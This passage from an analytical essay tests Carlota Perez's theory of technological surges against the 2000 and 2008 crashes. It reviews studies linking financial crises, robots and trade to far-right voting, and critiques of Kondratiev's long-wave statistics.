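The model predicts trouble after a technology crash, which doesn't easily fit either the quiet after 2000 or the upheaval after 2008. In April 2009 Perez responded that the two crashes were a single event, "the equivalent of 1929 developed in two stages". Opportunities in new technology drew investors into the first bubble, and cheap credit led them into the second.

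On this account, governments did not restrain finance after the first crash, so speculation resumed. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate cuts made borrowing cheap. China and the former Soviet bloc offered new markets, and their low wages made goods cheaper for Western households. Asian exporters invested much of their earnings in the United States, which made credit cheaper still. Computers also let banks design complicated securities and trade them across borders faster than anyone could supervise.

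The two bubbles were very different by Perez's own figures. Real interest rates were 6 to 7% during the technology boom, but in the 2000s they were the lowest since the 1970s. Technology companies made up 40 to 60% of new stock listings in the first boom and about 20% in the second, and the proportions for financial companies were almost exactly the reverse.

Her evidence that the bubbles belong together is weaker. The amounts covered by derivatives tied to interest rates and currencies grew by 457% between 1994 and 2000 and by 452% between 2001 and 2007, but this mainly shows that one kind of finance kept growing. The interest-rate cuts are a better link, because the Federal Reserve made some of them in response to the first crash. But the cuts were a policy choice, and a different choice might have produced a smaller housing boom.

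The double bubble argument is also weaker because Perez added it later. Wladawsky-Berger (2005), an IBM executive, described Perez as already calling for the kind of policy changes that had followed earlier crashes, so Perez was treating 2000 as the surge's crash well before 2008. The argument also implies a very long turning point. By 2022 this turning point had lasted more than 20 years, while the longest completed one lasted 14.

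Even if Perez is right, the double bubble changes what her model predicts. She argues that speculation in technology and speculation in finance were part of the same boom in the 1920s. If they were separate booms this time, the political damage followed the financial crash of 2008, not the technology crash of 2000.

### Shares, houses and debt

In *Leveraged bubbles*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) tested whether some bubbles do more economic damage than others. They collected data on share prices, house prices and bank lending for 17 rich countries from 1870 to 2013. They counted a bubble when an inflation-adjusted price rose more than one standard deviation above its trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. By this measure, the United States had a share bubble from 1998 to 2000 and a housing bubble from 2005 to 2007.

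They then followed output per person for five years after the start of each recession. They compared recessions that followed a bubble with those that didn't, and separated booms in which bank lending grew faster than the country's average from those in which it grew more slowly. The table shows how much output was lost by the fifth year, compared with a recession that followed no bubble.

| Bubble before the recession | Loss by year five, 1870–2013 | Loss by year five, 1948–2013 |
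|---|---|---|
| Shares, slow lending growth | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Shares, fast lending growth | 3.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Housing, slow lending growth | 4.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Housing, fast lending growth | 8.5 points | 7.5 points |

Five years after a recession with no bubble before it, output per person was typically about 7% above its previous peak, but after a recession that followed a housing bubble with fast lending growth, it was still slightly below that peak. For share-price bubbles, neither of the two post-war estimates of lost output is statistically distinguishable from zero.

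Housing bubbles were also much more likely than share bubbles to end in a financial crisis. Of the 25 post-war recessions that followed a housing bubble, with or without a share bubble, 14 involved a financial crisis, compared with seven of the 37 that followed a share bubble alone.

When share prices fall, the owners are poorer but usually owe nothing, whereas people who borrowed to buy a house still owe the full loan if it loses value. If enough of them cannot pay, the bank that lent to them may fail. The study does not quite prove this explanation, because Jordà and colleagues measured bank lending across the whole economy, not the money people borrowed to buy those shares or houses. But the results fit 2000 and 2008 well, and they suggest that the debts of AI companies may matter more than their share prices.

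### How far-right votes change after a crisis

In *Going to Extremes* (2015), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch asked whether banking crises have political effects that other slumps do not. They studied 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014, and 103 systemic financial crises. Their results for the far right start only in 1919, because they found no reliable way to classify extremist parties before then. Those results therefore do not cover the first two surges or the crash of the third.

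Their far-right category also includes parties that are not clearly extremist, such as the UK Independence Party, which they place in the grey area between extremism and right-wing populism. On the left, they include Italy's Five Star Movement along with communist parties.

Their main method, called local projections, traces what typically happens in the years after an event. They began with the year before each recession, when output peaked, and measured how much the far-right vote had changed one year later. They then estimated:

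change in far-right vote = country's usual change + F + N + effects of growth and inflation

Here F applies only to recessions that came with a financial crisis, and N only to those that did not. They repeated the calculation for two, three, four and five years after the peak. The five values of F, in order, give the typical path after a financial crisis. For years without an election, they used the most recent result, so part of the gradual rise reflects countries voting at different times.

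The far-right vote rose by about 8% in the first year and kept rising. Funke and colleagues give a rounded figure of 30% for the total increase by the fifth year, but they measured the change in logarithms, and an exact conversion of their estimate gives 39%.

Both are relative increases, so they add little to a small party's vote. If a far-right party has 5% of the vote when the crisis begins, a 30% increase takes it to 6.5% and a 39% increase takes it to about 7%. To reach 10%, the level that counts as a hit for extremism, a party would need to start at 7.7% and grow by 30%. The typical effect is far too small to turn a fringe party into a major one, as happened in Germany between 1928 and 1932.

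A simpler comparison gives a larger effect. The far right averaged about 6% of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Germany and Italy account for part of the increase between the wars, but the rise since 1950, which was 3.8 points, was more widespread. The relative increase remains when Funke and colleagues leave out both the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis.

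The far left did not gain significantly in any period. Funke and colleagues suggest in a later Foreign Affairs article that the right is more willing to blame foreigners and minorities, while the left is traditionally internationalist.

Smaller banking crises help test the double bubble, because many had no technology crash before them. Norway had a banking crisis in 1987, and its right-wing populist Progress Party went from 3.7% of the vote in 1985 to 13% in 1989. In Sweden, the new party New Democracy won 25 seats in 1991, a year after a crisis there. On Perez's account, both countries were in the middle of the installation period and the crash was still to come. A banking crisis can apparently change votes at any stage of a surge.

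### Ordinary recessions and deep slumps

After recessions without a financial crisis, the far-right vote rose by only about 8% in five years, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. Since 1950, the far right has clearly gained more after financial crises than after these ordinary recessions. Between the wars, it gained after both, and the difference could be due to chance.

Banking crises also tend to cause deeper recessions, so perhaps voters react to the depth of the slump rather than to the bank failures. Funke and colleagues tested this by looking at slumps that were at least as severe but involved no banking crisis. The far right gained almost nothing in the first four years after these slumps. In the fifth year the estimated gain jumps, and in the data since 1950 it is close to the estimate for financial crises, at 29 compared with 36 on their logarithmic scale. Such slumps are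 rare and the margin of error is very wide, so the jump may mean nothing. But the evidence that banking crises have a distinct effect on votes is weaker than the paper's summary implies.

They offer three reasons why voters might react more strongly to a banking crisis than to other slumps. People may blame politicians and bankers for a banking crisis but excuse a slump caused by a war or an oil shock. Governments usually rescue banks with public money, which is unpopular. A banking crisis also sets borrowers against lenders.

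Crises also made governing harder. Since 1950, the parties in government have lost more than four percentage points of the vote after a crisis, and parliaments have gained about one extra party. Funke and colleagues found no such change before the Second World War. In the last stage of Perez's sequence, reforms are supposed to end the turning point, but a government with a small majority may struggle to pass them. Roosevelt, by contrast, had large majorities in Congress for the New Deal.

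### Hungarians who borrowed Swiss francs

Comparisons between countries cannot fully separate the effects of a banking crisis from those of whatever else happened at the time. ECFR's *Ten years after Lehman* argues that it is hard to find a country that had a severe banking crisis in 2007–09 and no populist surge. But Ireland had one of the worst crises, and no far-right party won a seat there in the next two elections. Finnish banks came through 2008 fairly well, yet the True Finns, who opposed bailouts for other euro countries, rose from 4.1% of the vote in 2007 to 19.1% in 2011.

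In *Financial Crisis, Creditor-Debtor Conflict, and Populism*, Gyöngyösi and Verner (2020) avoided this problem by comparing places within Hungary. From 2000 the government subsidized mortgages in forints, the national currency. It cut the subsidy in 2004, and foreign banks began offering loans in Swiss francs at lower interest rates. By September 2008 about two-thirds of household debt was in foreign currency, nearly all of it in francs.

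The forint then lost 23% of its value against the franc before the election of April 2010. Families who earned forints but had borrowed in francs suddenly owed much more, while those who had borrowed in forints did not. Which loan a family had depended largely on whether it borrowed before or after the subsidy was cut. Forecasters had not expected the fall, so few borrowers could have predicted it.

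Hungary's far right, mainly the party Jobbik, went from 2.2% of the vote in 2006 to 16.7% in 2010. Gyöngyösi and Verner compared its gains across 3,475 postal districts with similar total debt but different shares of foreign-currency loans, which became more expensive to repay when Hungary's currency fell. An unexpected rise in debt equal to 10% of local income added 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points to the far-right vote. The average rise was 8.7% of income. By their preferred estimate, the fall in the currency accounts for about 3 points of the far right's gain, or a fifth.

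Districts with more franc loans were poorer and less educated, which could also explain the result. But the far-right vote had moved in much the same way in both kinds of district before the crisis, and the effect remained after Gyöngyösi and Verner controlled for those differences. Their loan data are less reliable, because the credit register only began recording all loans in 2012 and they had to reconstruct the earlier figures. The register still covered about 80% of housing debt, and other ways of estimating the missing figures gave similar results.

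Jobbik seems to have won these votes by promising debt relief while other parties said little about it. The far-right vote rose where more people defaulted on foreign-currency loans, but not where more defaulted on forint loans. Those forint borrowers were just as poor, but Jobbik had made them no special promise. The exposed districts were also no more hostile to migrants in a 2016 referendum. After German banks failed in 1931, by contrast, the Nazis won votes by blaming a Jewish banker.

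Poland had a similar experience when the Swiss franc jumped in value in 2015. *Credit Shocks and Populism* (Pizzigolotto and Fraccaroli, 2022) cites a study by John Ahlquist, Mark Copelovitch and Stefanie Walter, which found that affected borrowers were more likely to switch their support from the government to populist parties offering a more generous rescue.

Pizzigolotto and Fraccaroli studied Commerzbank, Germany's second-largest private bank, which lost heavily on foreign investments in 2008 and cut its lending at home. Support for populists rose more in the counties whose companies relied on the bank. But by their rough calculation, the lending cut explains only about 8% of the rise in the populist vote between 2009 and 2017.

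These studies make it very likely that financial crises win votes for populists and the far right. They attribute only a fifth of the rise in Hungary and 8% in Germany to the crisis, but the true shares are probably larger because, as with Danatbank, comparing places misses any nationwide effect. Trade, automation or immigration may explain the rest.

### How long the effect lasts

Funke and colleagues found that the far right's gains began to shrink about five years after a crisis and were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after the eighth year. But the estimate for the tenth year was still up to 20%, so the gains may not have disappeared.

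The three economists' data ended in 2014, too early to show how long the effects of the 2008 crisis would last. They later concluded in *The Financial Crisis Is Still Empowering Far-Right Populists* that this surge had outlasted earlier ones. In 2024 they wrote in *Populists in Power* that populism in government was still rising.

One explanation is that the economic damage lasted. In the German counties that relied on Commerzbank, output had not caught up nine years after the crisis. Another is that other parties adopted the far right's policies. In Hungary, Jobbik never joined a government, but the ruling party, Fidesz, adopted its plans for debt relief and then several others, including a fence on the southern border. A third explanation, which becomes more likely the longer the surge goes on, is that by the late 2010s voters were reacting to something other than the 2008 crisis.

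### Verdicts on the computing surge

| Claim | Closest event | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Collapse of technology shares in 2000 | 29 years after the start of the surge | Hit |
| Extremism | Jobbik's rise in Hungary, 2010 | 10 years after the crash of 2000, 2 years after that of 2008 | Partial hit: wrong country |
| Settlement | None that concerns computing | Time limit of 2020 for the first crash, 2028 for the second | Miss so far |

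The Hungarian party Jobbik counts as extremist because it had a paramilitary wing, which Hungarian courts banned in 2009. Only the date connects the party's success to the crash of 2000. The link to the 2008 crash is far stronger, but that crash on its own would not fit the pattern of past technological revolutions, because it concerned mortgages and came 37 years after the technological surge began.

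Donald Trump won the US presidency in 2016, eight years after the second crash. His campaign was populist, but it does not meet the test for extremism because it sought power through an ordinary election and did not propose to abolish the constitutional order. Some readers will disagree, pointing for instance to Trump's call to ban Muslims from entering the country. Trump's supporters tried to override an election by force when they stormed the Capitol in January 2021, but that was after the ten-year window had ended.

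Even if 2016 counts as extremism, the sequence is incomplete because no settlement has followed. Congress tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002 and on banks in 2010, but neither law did much to change who gains or loses from computers. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended health insurance to millions of people, but it responded to medical costs and gaps in coverage that had little to do with computing.

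## Automation, trade and the populist vote, 1990 to 2022

Financial crises explain only part of the rise of populism, which in some countries began without one. Austria had not had a banking crisis when its Freedom Party won 27% of the vote in October 1999. The party joined the government in February 2000, a month before US technology shares peaked. It belongs to the radical right, a family of nationalist parties that oppose immigration. Many of these parties work within the constitutional order, so a vote for one is not necessarily a vote for extremism.

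Between 1990 and 2022, factories in rich countries were installing robots, and many were losing business to China. If these changes on their own affected how people voted, technology can destabilize politics without an economic crash.

### Measuring exposure to robots

Nobody has counted the robots in every town, so researchers estimate a town's exposure from the jobs it used to have. Suppose car makers across the country add ten robots for every thousand of their workers. A town where a fifth of workers build cars then has an exposure of two robots per thousand workers, and a town where one in fifty builds cars has an exposure of 0.2. Repeating this for every industry and adding up the results gives the total:

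exposure = sum over industries of (industry's earlier share of local jobs × national rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

The job shares come from an earlier year because robots may already have changed the current ones. The national figure is useful because events in one town hardly affect it. But the method works only if, without robots, towns with many car plants would have voted like similar towns with none.

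### Robots and the 2016 election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, used this method for 3,108 American counties. They compared the growth in robots from 2011 to 2015 with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016. In the simplest comparison, each extra robot per thousand workers went with a two-point larger swing to Donald Trump. The figure fell to 0.5 points after they controlled for education, race, factory work, Chinese imports and differences between states. It rose to 1.3 points when they based exposure on each area's industries in 1980, which recent local troubles could not have influenced.

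By this last estimate, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure swung about 0.9 points further to Trump than a county at the 25th percentile.

Frey and colleagues also calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won if exposure to robots had grown by 95% less. Michigan would have moved almost four points toward her, but she also needed Pennsylvania, which she would have won by 0.01% of the vote, or several hundred ballots out of six million. The margin of error on the underlying estimate is more than half the size of the estimate itself. The evidence that robots helped Trump is fairly good, but the claim that they decided the election is unreliable.

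The effect also looks too large to come only from people who lost their jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each extra robot in an American area eliminated about six jobs there. One more robot per thousand workers would therefore eliminate about 0.6% of jobs, yet it moved 1.3% of the vote. Even if everyone who lost a job had switched to Trump, they would account for only about half of the swing. Either people who kept their jobs changed their votes too, or the robot figures partly reflect other changes in factory towns.

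### Chinese imports

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) measured each American area's exposure to Chinese imports in much the same way as exposure to robots. They used only the import growth that came from China's increasing capacity to export, since American demand for a product could rise for reasons that also affected local jobs.

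Exposure barely changed the Republicans' share of the congressional vote, but it helped them win close districts. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in a heavily exposed district than in a lightly exposed one. The corresponding difference in the Republican presidential vote between 2000 and 2016 was about one percentage point, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

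The same economic shock helped conservative Republicans in counties with a white majority. Elsewhere, it raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both groups of counties. Autor and colleagues warn that dividing the data this way makes false positives more likely, and they call their overall evidence "strong though not definitive". Yi Che and colleagues found that competition from China hurt Republican presidential candidates in elections from 1992 to 2008.

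Autor and colleagues calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Frey and colleagues attribute Trump's wins in the same three states to robots. Both could be right, because Trump won the three states by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, and almost anything that swayed one voter in a hundred could have changed the result.

The timing offers some support for Perez's argument that a boom hides people's losses and a recession reveals them. Imports grew fastest soon after 2001, but exposed districts did not become more likely to elect a Republican until 2010, after the financial crisis. Some laid-off factory workers may have found jobs in construction until the housing market collapsed. But 2010 was also Barack Obama's first midterm election, and conservative anger about the bank rescues and the new health law was strong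 everywhere. Exposed districts may simply have had more voters open to that anger.

### The radical right in western Europe

In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 83 elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They compared districts within the same election, so national events such as a recession could not explain the differences. The radical right's vote share was 1.8 percentage points higher in districts whose exposure to automation was one standard deviation higher, a large effect given that its average share was only 5.7%.

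Regional figures don't distinguish between a graduate and a machinist who live on the same street. A person's current job can also be a misleading measure of exposure to automation, because someone who lost a job in a car plant and now cleans a restaurant would seem safe from robots. Anelli and colleagues therefore used surveys from the early 1990s to estimate which jobs a person of a given age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots became common. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do each job and how fast robots were spreading in the person's country.

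Anelli, Colantone and Stanig published results for 13 countries in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021). According to Bocconi University, where all three work, people at the 75th percentile of exposure to robot adoption were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. Average support for the radical right was about 5%.

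The individual effect is larger than the regional one but less certain. The individual measure depends heavily on education, age and sex, and men with little education may prefer the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. The regional results are less open to this objection and show an effect in the same direction.

In the 2019 paper, the mainstream left lost support among exposed voters, although the left usually promises more help for people who lose their jobs. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Piero Stanig said that the decline of trade unions was probably part of the reason. A later study by Anelli and others found that union membership fell in European regions more exposed to robots. This happened because jobs moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weak ones, not because members left their unions in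 large numbers.

### Workers who gained from computers

Robots are a narrow measure of technology. More than 90% of Britain's robots are in manufacturing, whereas almost every industry has bought computers and software. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll studied this broader change in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*. They used British surveys from 1997 to 2017 that questioned the same people year after year, about 61,000 in all, and measured how much computing equipment and software each person's industry had per worker.

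Following the same person within one industry avoids many of the problems with comparing towns, because a worker's upbringing and personality don't change. When an industry's computing equipment rose by £1,000 per worker, graduates' pay rose by about 40p an hour, while the pay of workers with no qualifications fell by about 16p. Roughly 60% of workers had enough education to gain, and about 20% were in groups that lost.

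Graduates, who were the winners, became more satisfied with whichever party was in power. The same £1,000 increase raised their support for the governing party by about 1.5 percentage points and for the Conservatives by about 0.6 points. Most of the Conservative gain came after the party took office in 2010. The increase also made graduates more likely to vote.

Support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, seems to have risen among workers with no qualifications. But these workers made up only about 4% of the people surveyed after 2013, and the estimate is very imprecise. The main results also exclude people who stopped working, so they probably understate the anger of those who lost most.

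These findings are compatible with the studies of robots. A technology can make most workers more content and still help populists if the workers it hurts live close together and change their votes more readily than those it helps. Computers may therefore have steadied British politics overall while robots unsettled particular factory towns. The findings also imply that a technology that hurt educated workers would weaken a group that has tended to support the government of the day.

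### Culture and status

Many political scientists doubt that economic losses are the main cause of populism. Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argue in *Cultural Backlash* (2019) that younger, educated people in rich countries have become much more liberal about religion, sex and immigration. Older and less educated people with traditional values came to feel like strangers in their own country, and populists won their votes by promising to reverse the change. Norris and Inglehart argue that half a century of changing values caused this reaction, though hard times can strengthen it.

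The cultural account explains why populists often campaign on immigration and national identity instead of wages. It explains less well why exposed regions moved further toward populists than other regions in the same country, unless values also changed faster there. The political scientist Armin Schäfer also challenges the account's central claim. He finds that the gaps in values between generations are fairly small and that older Europeans are not especially likely to vote for populists.

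To test whether values could explain their results, Anelli and colleagues controlled for people's occupational class, basic values and views on gay rights. The effect of robots on the radical-right vote shrank by about a quarter. That reduction may overstate the independent role of culture, because losing work can change a person's values. In an experiment they describe, people who had to choose whom to lay off chose more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

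Loss of status may connect the economic and cultural accounts. Noam Gidron and Peter Hall found that men with little education felt they had lost standing between the late 1980s and 2014, and that people who rated their own standing as low were more likely to support the radical right. In *The Declining Middle* (2020), Thomas Kurer followed workers in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators. Most kept their jobs, because employers shrank these occupations mainly by not replacing people who retired. Support for the populist right grew mostly among workers who stayed employed but saw their position slip relative to others. Those who became unemployed were more likely to stop voting.

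This would help explain why the votes shifted by robots outnumbered the jobs they eliminated. A machinist who still has a job may notice that the plant no longer hires young people and that neighbours' children need a degree to earn as much.

State compensation may therefore do little to calm voters. In *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (2019), Jane Gingrich found little sign that workers at risk from automation were less drawn to the populist right in countries that spent more on helping them. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that compensation fails. But unemployment benefit replaces part of a lost wage, which does nothing for someone who still has a job and fears losing status.

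### Tariffs instead of a settlement

Much of the anger about lost factory work turned against trade and immigration. Trump hardly mentioned technology in the 2016 campaign, though he promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs that had often been lost to automation. In a 2017 survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 58% of Americans did want limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines. But Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik found that people tend to favour protection from imports even when technology caused the job losses.

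The main American response was therefore tariffs on Chinese goods, which Trump imposed from 2018 and Joe Biden mostly kept. The tariffs changed who paid for trade, but they included no tax on robots, retraining for machinists or sharing of software companies' profits.

The European Union did more to regulate computing. Its data protection law, which took effect in 2018, gave people rights over the information companies hold about them, and a 2022 law restricted the largest online platforms. The data protection law came within 20 years of the 2000 crash, though not in the core country. It is closer to a settlement than anything Congress passed, but it does not count as even a partial hit because it protects privacy and does little to change how the income from computers is divided.

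### A turning point that keeps moving

Perez has changed her view several times of when the computer age would reach its golden age.

| Date | Perez's view of the computing surge |
|---|---|
| 2002 | The collapse of technology shares in 2000 and 2001 is the turning point |
| 2009 | The crashes of 2000 and 2007–08 are two stages of one collapse |
| About 2017 | The crisis continues, and a third crash is plausible |
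| 2019 | The present resembles the 1930s |
| 2022 | The golden age is "long delayed" |
| 2024 | The golden age is still to come, and AI is part of the computing surge |

Perez gave several reasons for the delay in *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?*, a discussion published by strategy+business. People live longer, so an older generation has been slower to hand power to people who grew up with computers. Global companies depend less on customers at home than car makers did in the 1950s, so low pay at home hurts them less. And the 2008 crisis did not frighten leaders into large reforms. In a 2022 essay, which she summarizes in *Articles and Blogs*, she names "China and decoupled global finance" as the main causes.

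Some of these reasons are persuasive. A company that makes its products in Asia and sells them worldwide has little to gain from high wages in Ohio. Governments also rescued the banks quickly enough in 2008 to avoid a second Great Depression, which may have reduced the pressure for reform. But Perez offered them after the golden age had failed to arrive. If a turning point can last until a settlement appears, no delay can be evidence against the model.

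The surge began in 1971 and should last 50 to 60 years, so it should end between 2021 and 2031. That leaves too little time for a deployment period of two or three decades, unless this surge is much longer than the others.

Stratechery suggests a simpler reading, that the dot-com crash was the turning point and the golden age followed it. More than four billion people gained access to the internet, and established companies such as Apple and Google earned some of the best returns. If this is right, the technology spread without a settlement like the one in the 1940s. This reading fits the first date Perez gave but contradicts her claim that gains spread widely only after new institutions are in place.

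The studies of robots and imports do not change the conclusions about the computing surge, because the radical right made its gains in western Europe, outside the core country. But they weaken the supposed link between crashes and extremism, since the radical right was already gaining votes in Europe before the crash of 2000.

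## Long-wave theory, its critics and the five cases counted

Perez can keep moving the turning point of the computer age partly because she does not tie her surges to statistics on output. Her predecessors did, claiming that prices and production rise and fall in long waves of about 50 years. Economists have tested that claim for a century, and the evidence is fairly good for prices but much weaker for output.

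### From Kondratiev to Perez

In the 1920s Nikolai Kondratiev directed a Moscow institute that studied business cycles. He gathered 25 data series on prices, wages, interest rates, trade and output, mainly from Britain, France and the United States, and concluded that they moved in waves. English wholesale prices, for example, reached lows in 1789, 1849 and 1896 and highs in 1814, 1873 and 1920.

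Kondratiev believed that capitalism itself generated the waves. He argued that economic conditions governed when wars, gold discoveries and inventions happened, even though these seemed to come from outside the economy. Marxist critics, including Trotsky, saw this as a challenge to Marx, because an economy that always recovered would never reach its final crisis. Stalin's government executed Kondratiev in 1938, though Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, attributes this less to the theory than to his support for farming and markets.

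Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist at Harvard, put technology at the centre of the theory in *Business Cycles* (1939). In his account, a few entrepreneurs profit from a radical innovation, imitators follow, and investment rises until the opportunities run out. He dated one wave from 1787 to 1842, a railway wave from 1843 to 1897, and a third from 1898. He also wrote equations in which a 57-year wave contained six cycles of nine and a half years, each made up of three shorter ones. But he never measured how well the equations matched real figures, as Hecht (2023) points out in *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*

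The British economist Christopher Freeman developed Schumpeter's approach in the 1980s, partly with Perez. They argued that a new technology brings general prosperity only when laws, labour relations and other institutions suit it. The 1920s were a problem for them, because Schumpeter's scheme dated a downturn from 1925, in the middle of an American boom. Perez found this disturbing, since most of the technologies behind the post-war boom were already spreading. She began dating the waves by how far each technology had spread instead of by output, which gave her the five great surges. Freeman kept the older term in *As Time Goes By* (2001), a history he wrote with the Portuguese economist Francisco Louçã.

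### Trends and moving averages

Kondratiev had to separate the waves from ordinary growth. For each growing series he fitted a smooth curve to represent the long-run trend, and calculated how far each year's figure lay above or below it. He then averaged these differences over nine years:

smoothed value for year t = (d(t−4) + d(t−3) + … + d(t+4)) ÷ 9

Here d is the difference from the trend. Ordinary business cycles lasted about nine years, so he expected the averaging to remove them and leave only slower movements.

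Both steps can create waves that are not there. Suppose output grows by exactly 2% every year. On a graph it curves upward, so a straight trend line lies below it at both ends and above it in the middle. Output minus trend therefore falls and then rises, as if the economy had been through a long slump.

Kondratiev used a straight line for some series and more complicated curves for others. His trend for English coal output was

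10^(3.6614 + 0.0063x − 0.000094x²)

where x counts the years from a fixed date. Nothing in economics says that coal should follow this curve. A Russian colleague, D. I. Oparin, extended some of the series into the 1920s and fitted new curves. According to Goldstein, in *The Long Wave Debate 3*, this produced waves with a different size and timing.

Eugen Slutsky, who worked under Kondratiev at the institute, found the problem with the averaging. In 1927 he proved that a moving average of random numbers can rise and fall in a regular-looking cycle. The nine-year average for 1850 uses the figures for 1846 to 1854, and the average for 1851 uses those for 1847 to 1855. They share eight figures out of nine, so they cannot differ much. If the original numbers are random, the correlation between two averages taken k years apart is

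1 − k/9, for k up to 9

In a nine-year moving average of unrelated yearly figures, the correlation between values is 0.89 for neighbouring years and still 0.44 for years five apart. A few high figures close together can therefore lift the average for most of a decade. Subtracting a trend removes the slowest movements and averaging removes the fastest, so what remains tends to look like a medium or long wave.

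Slutsky proved that Kondratiev's method could have produced false waves, but not that it did. The price waves are visible in the raw figures, from which Kondratiev usually took his dates. For example, he dated a low point in English wholesale prices to 1849, while Hecht finds that the smoothed series reached it in 1830. Slutsky thought business cycles were at least roughly regular.

### What the theory has to show

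Simon Kuznets, an American economist who helped create modern national income statistics, reviewed Schumpeter's book in 1940. Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, summarizes three of his objections. Schumpeter had not shown that the waves existed in output as well as prices, had not shown that radical innovations came in bunches, as his theory seemed to require, and had not explained why they should. Kuznets also argued that innovations arrive at random and spread at very different speeds, so their effects should overlap instead of forming one large wave. Kleinknecht, who thinks there is evidence for long waves since the late nineteenth century, concedes that Kuznets was essentially right on those three objections.

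In *Technological innovation and long waves* (1994), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg accepts that long-run growth varies greatly, but asks whether the variation is more than a sum of random events. He and Claudio Frischtak had argued in the 1980s that a technological theory of long waves must meet four requirements. It must show that innovation causes growth, since growth may also encourage firms to innovate. It must explain the timing, including the delay between an invention and its widespread use. It must show that the effects are large enough to move the whole economy, and it must identify what makes the process repeat.

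Perez gives a reasonable explanation of why technological surges recur, arguing that investors look for new technologies when the old industries stop growing. Her account of their timing is weaker, because cheap inputs and restless investors could produce a new surge every 20 years or every 90. The best evidence for a regular interval comes from transport and energy systems, which have replaced one another roughly every 50 years. But Silverberg notes that other technologies spread faster and at less regular intervals, and calls the 50-year interval between infrastructure systems a mystery.

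### Prices and output

American prices rose by an average of 1.7% a year from 1800 to 1814, fell by 1.9% a year until 1843, rose by 0.9% until 1864, fell by 1.4% until 1896 and then rose quickly until 1920. These figures, which Goldstein takes from the economist David Gordon, look like waves, but the three peaks of 1814, 1864 and 1920 all came near the end of a major war, and wars usually raise prices. Kondratiev would have answered that the waves help to cause the wars, but three wars are too few to settle whether he was right.

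Spectral analysis is a stricter test because no one has to choose the dates of upswings and downswings. It splits a series into regular waves of every length and measures how much each contributes. A true 50-year wave should stand out as a peak. The economist Casper van Ewijk found such a peak, at around 50 to 60 years, in British, French, German and American prices between 1770 and 1930. It disappeared when he extended the data to 1977. He found no long wave in output, investment or trade in Britain, France and the United States, and earlier work on real growth in those countries and Germany had not found one either.

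These tests rely on little data. Van Ewijk thought that spectral analysis needed at least three complete waves, or about 150 years of data. Economic series also tend to have a smooth spectrum, in which slow movements are larger than fast ones and no single cycle length stands out. Silverberg suspects that many reported long waves are small random peaks in such a spectrum.

Wavelet analysis lets the length of a cycle change over time. Marco Gallegati and colleagues applied it to prices from 1791 to 2012 and found waves with dates close to Kondratiev's, averaging about 58 years in Britain and France and 50 in the United States. This is better evidence than van Ewijk had that price waves continued after 1930. However, a method that allows irregular cycles will also find them more easily.

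Studies of output disagree more. Of the 16 tests Goldstein lists, 11 found long waves, some only weakly, and five did not. The method seems to matter. Seven of the 16 compared average growth in periods already labelled as upswings and downswings, and six of those seven found waves. If researchers choose the periods after looking at the figures, the "upswings" will show faster growth even in random data. Kondratiev found waves in only 11 of his 21 series on production and consumption.

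In the most favourable recent test, Hecht repeated Kondratiev's calculations for 16 series and also used a newer statistical model that estimates the trend and three cycles together. The long cycle averaged 49 years in the newer model and 45 with Kondratiev's method. It appeared in coal, iron and lead production as well as in prices. The newer model also measures how strongly a cycle persists without new shocks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly every series scored above 0.98.

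Hecht's results show that Kondratiev mostly calculated correctly, but they provide less evidence on whether the waves are real. The data are largely Kondratiev's own and stop by 1925. For French prices, the model gave a 61-year wave from 68 years of figures, barely more than one full wave. A single slow swing in a short series can easily look self-sustaining. In older English data, Hecht found waves of about 50 years in a general price index from 1661 to 1790, but much shorter ones in wheat prices from 1600 to 1790.

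### Whether major innovations cluster

In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch revived Schumpeter's theory by claiming that major innovations cluster in depressions. He argued that firms have little reason to take risks while old products sell well, but turn to radical ideas when profits fall. Freeman and others criticized his list of innovations because he had taken it from a source that concentrated on inventions and was never meant to be representative.

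Kleinknecht tried to reduce the effect of any one person's judgement by pooling three lists of innovations, so that an innovation on all three counted three times. In the pooled data, innovations came in two waves after the mid-nineteenth century, each about 10 to 15 years ahead of a wave in economic growth. The data showed very little sign of earlier waves, which is a problem for Perez, whose first two surges began in 1771 and 1829. Kleinknecht accepts that statistics alone cannot prove a regular cycle from so few waves.

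Random events also bunch together. If innovations arrive independently at a steady average rate, some decades will have several and others none. The number per year then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. Clustering beyond what chance produces should make the variance larger than the average. Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen used this fact in *Breaking the waves* (2000). They combined earlier lists, counted each innovation once and allowed for the long-run rise in the rate of innovation.

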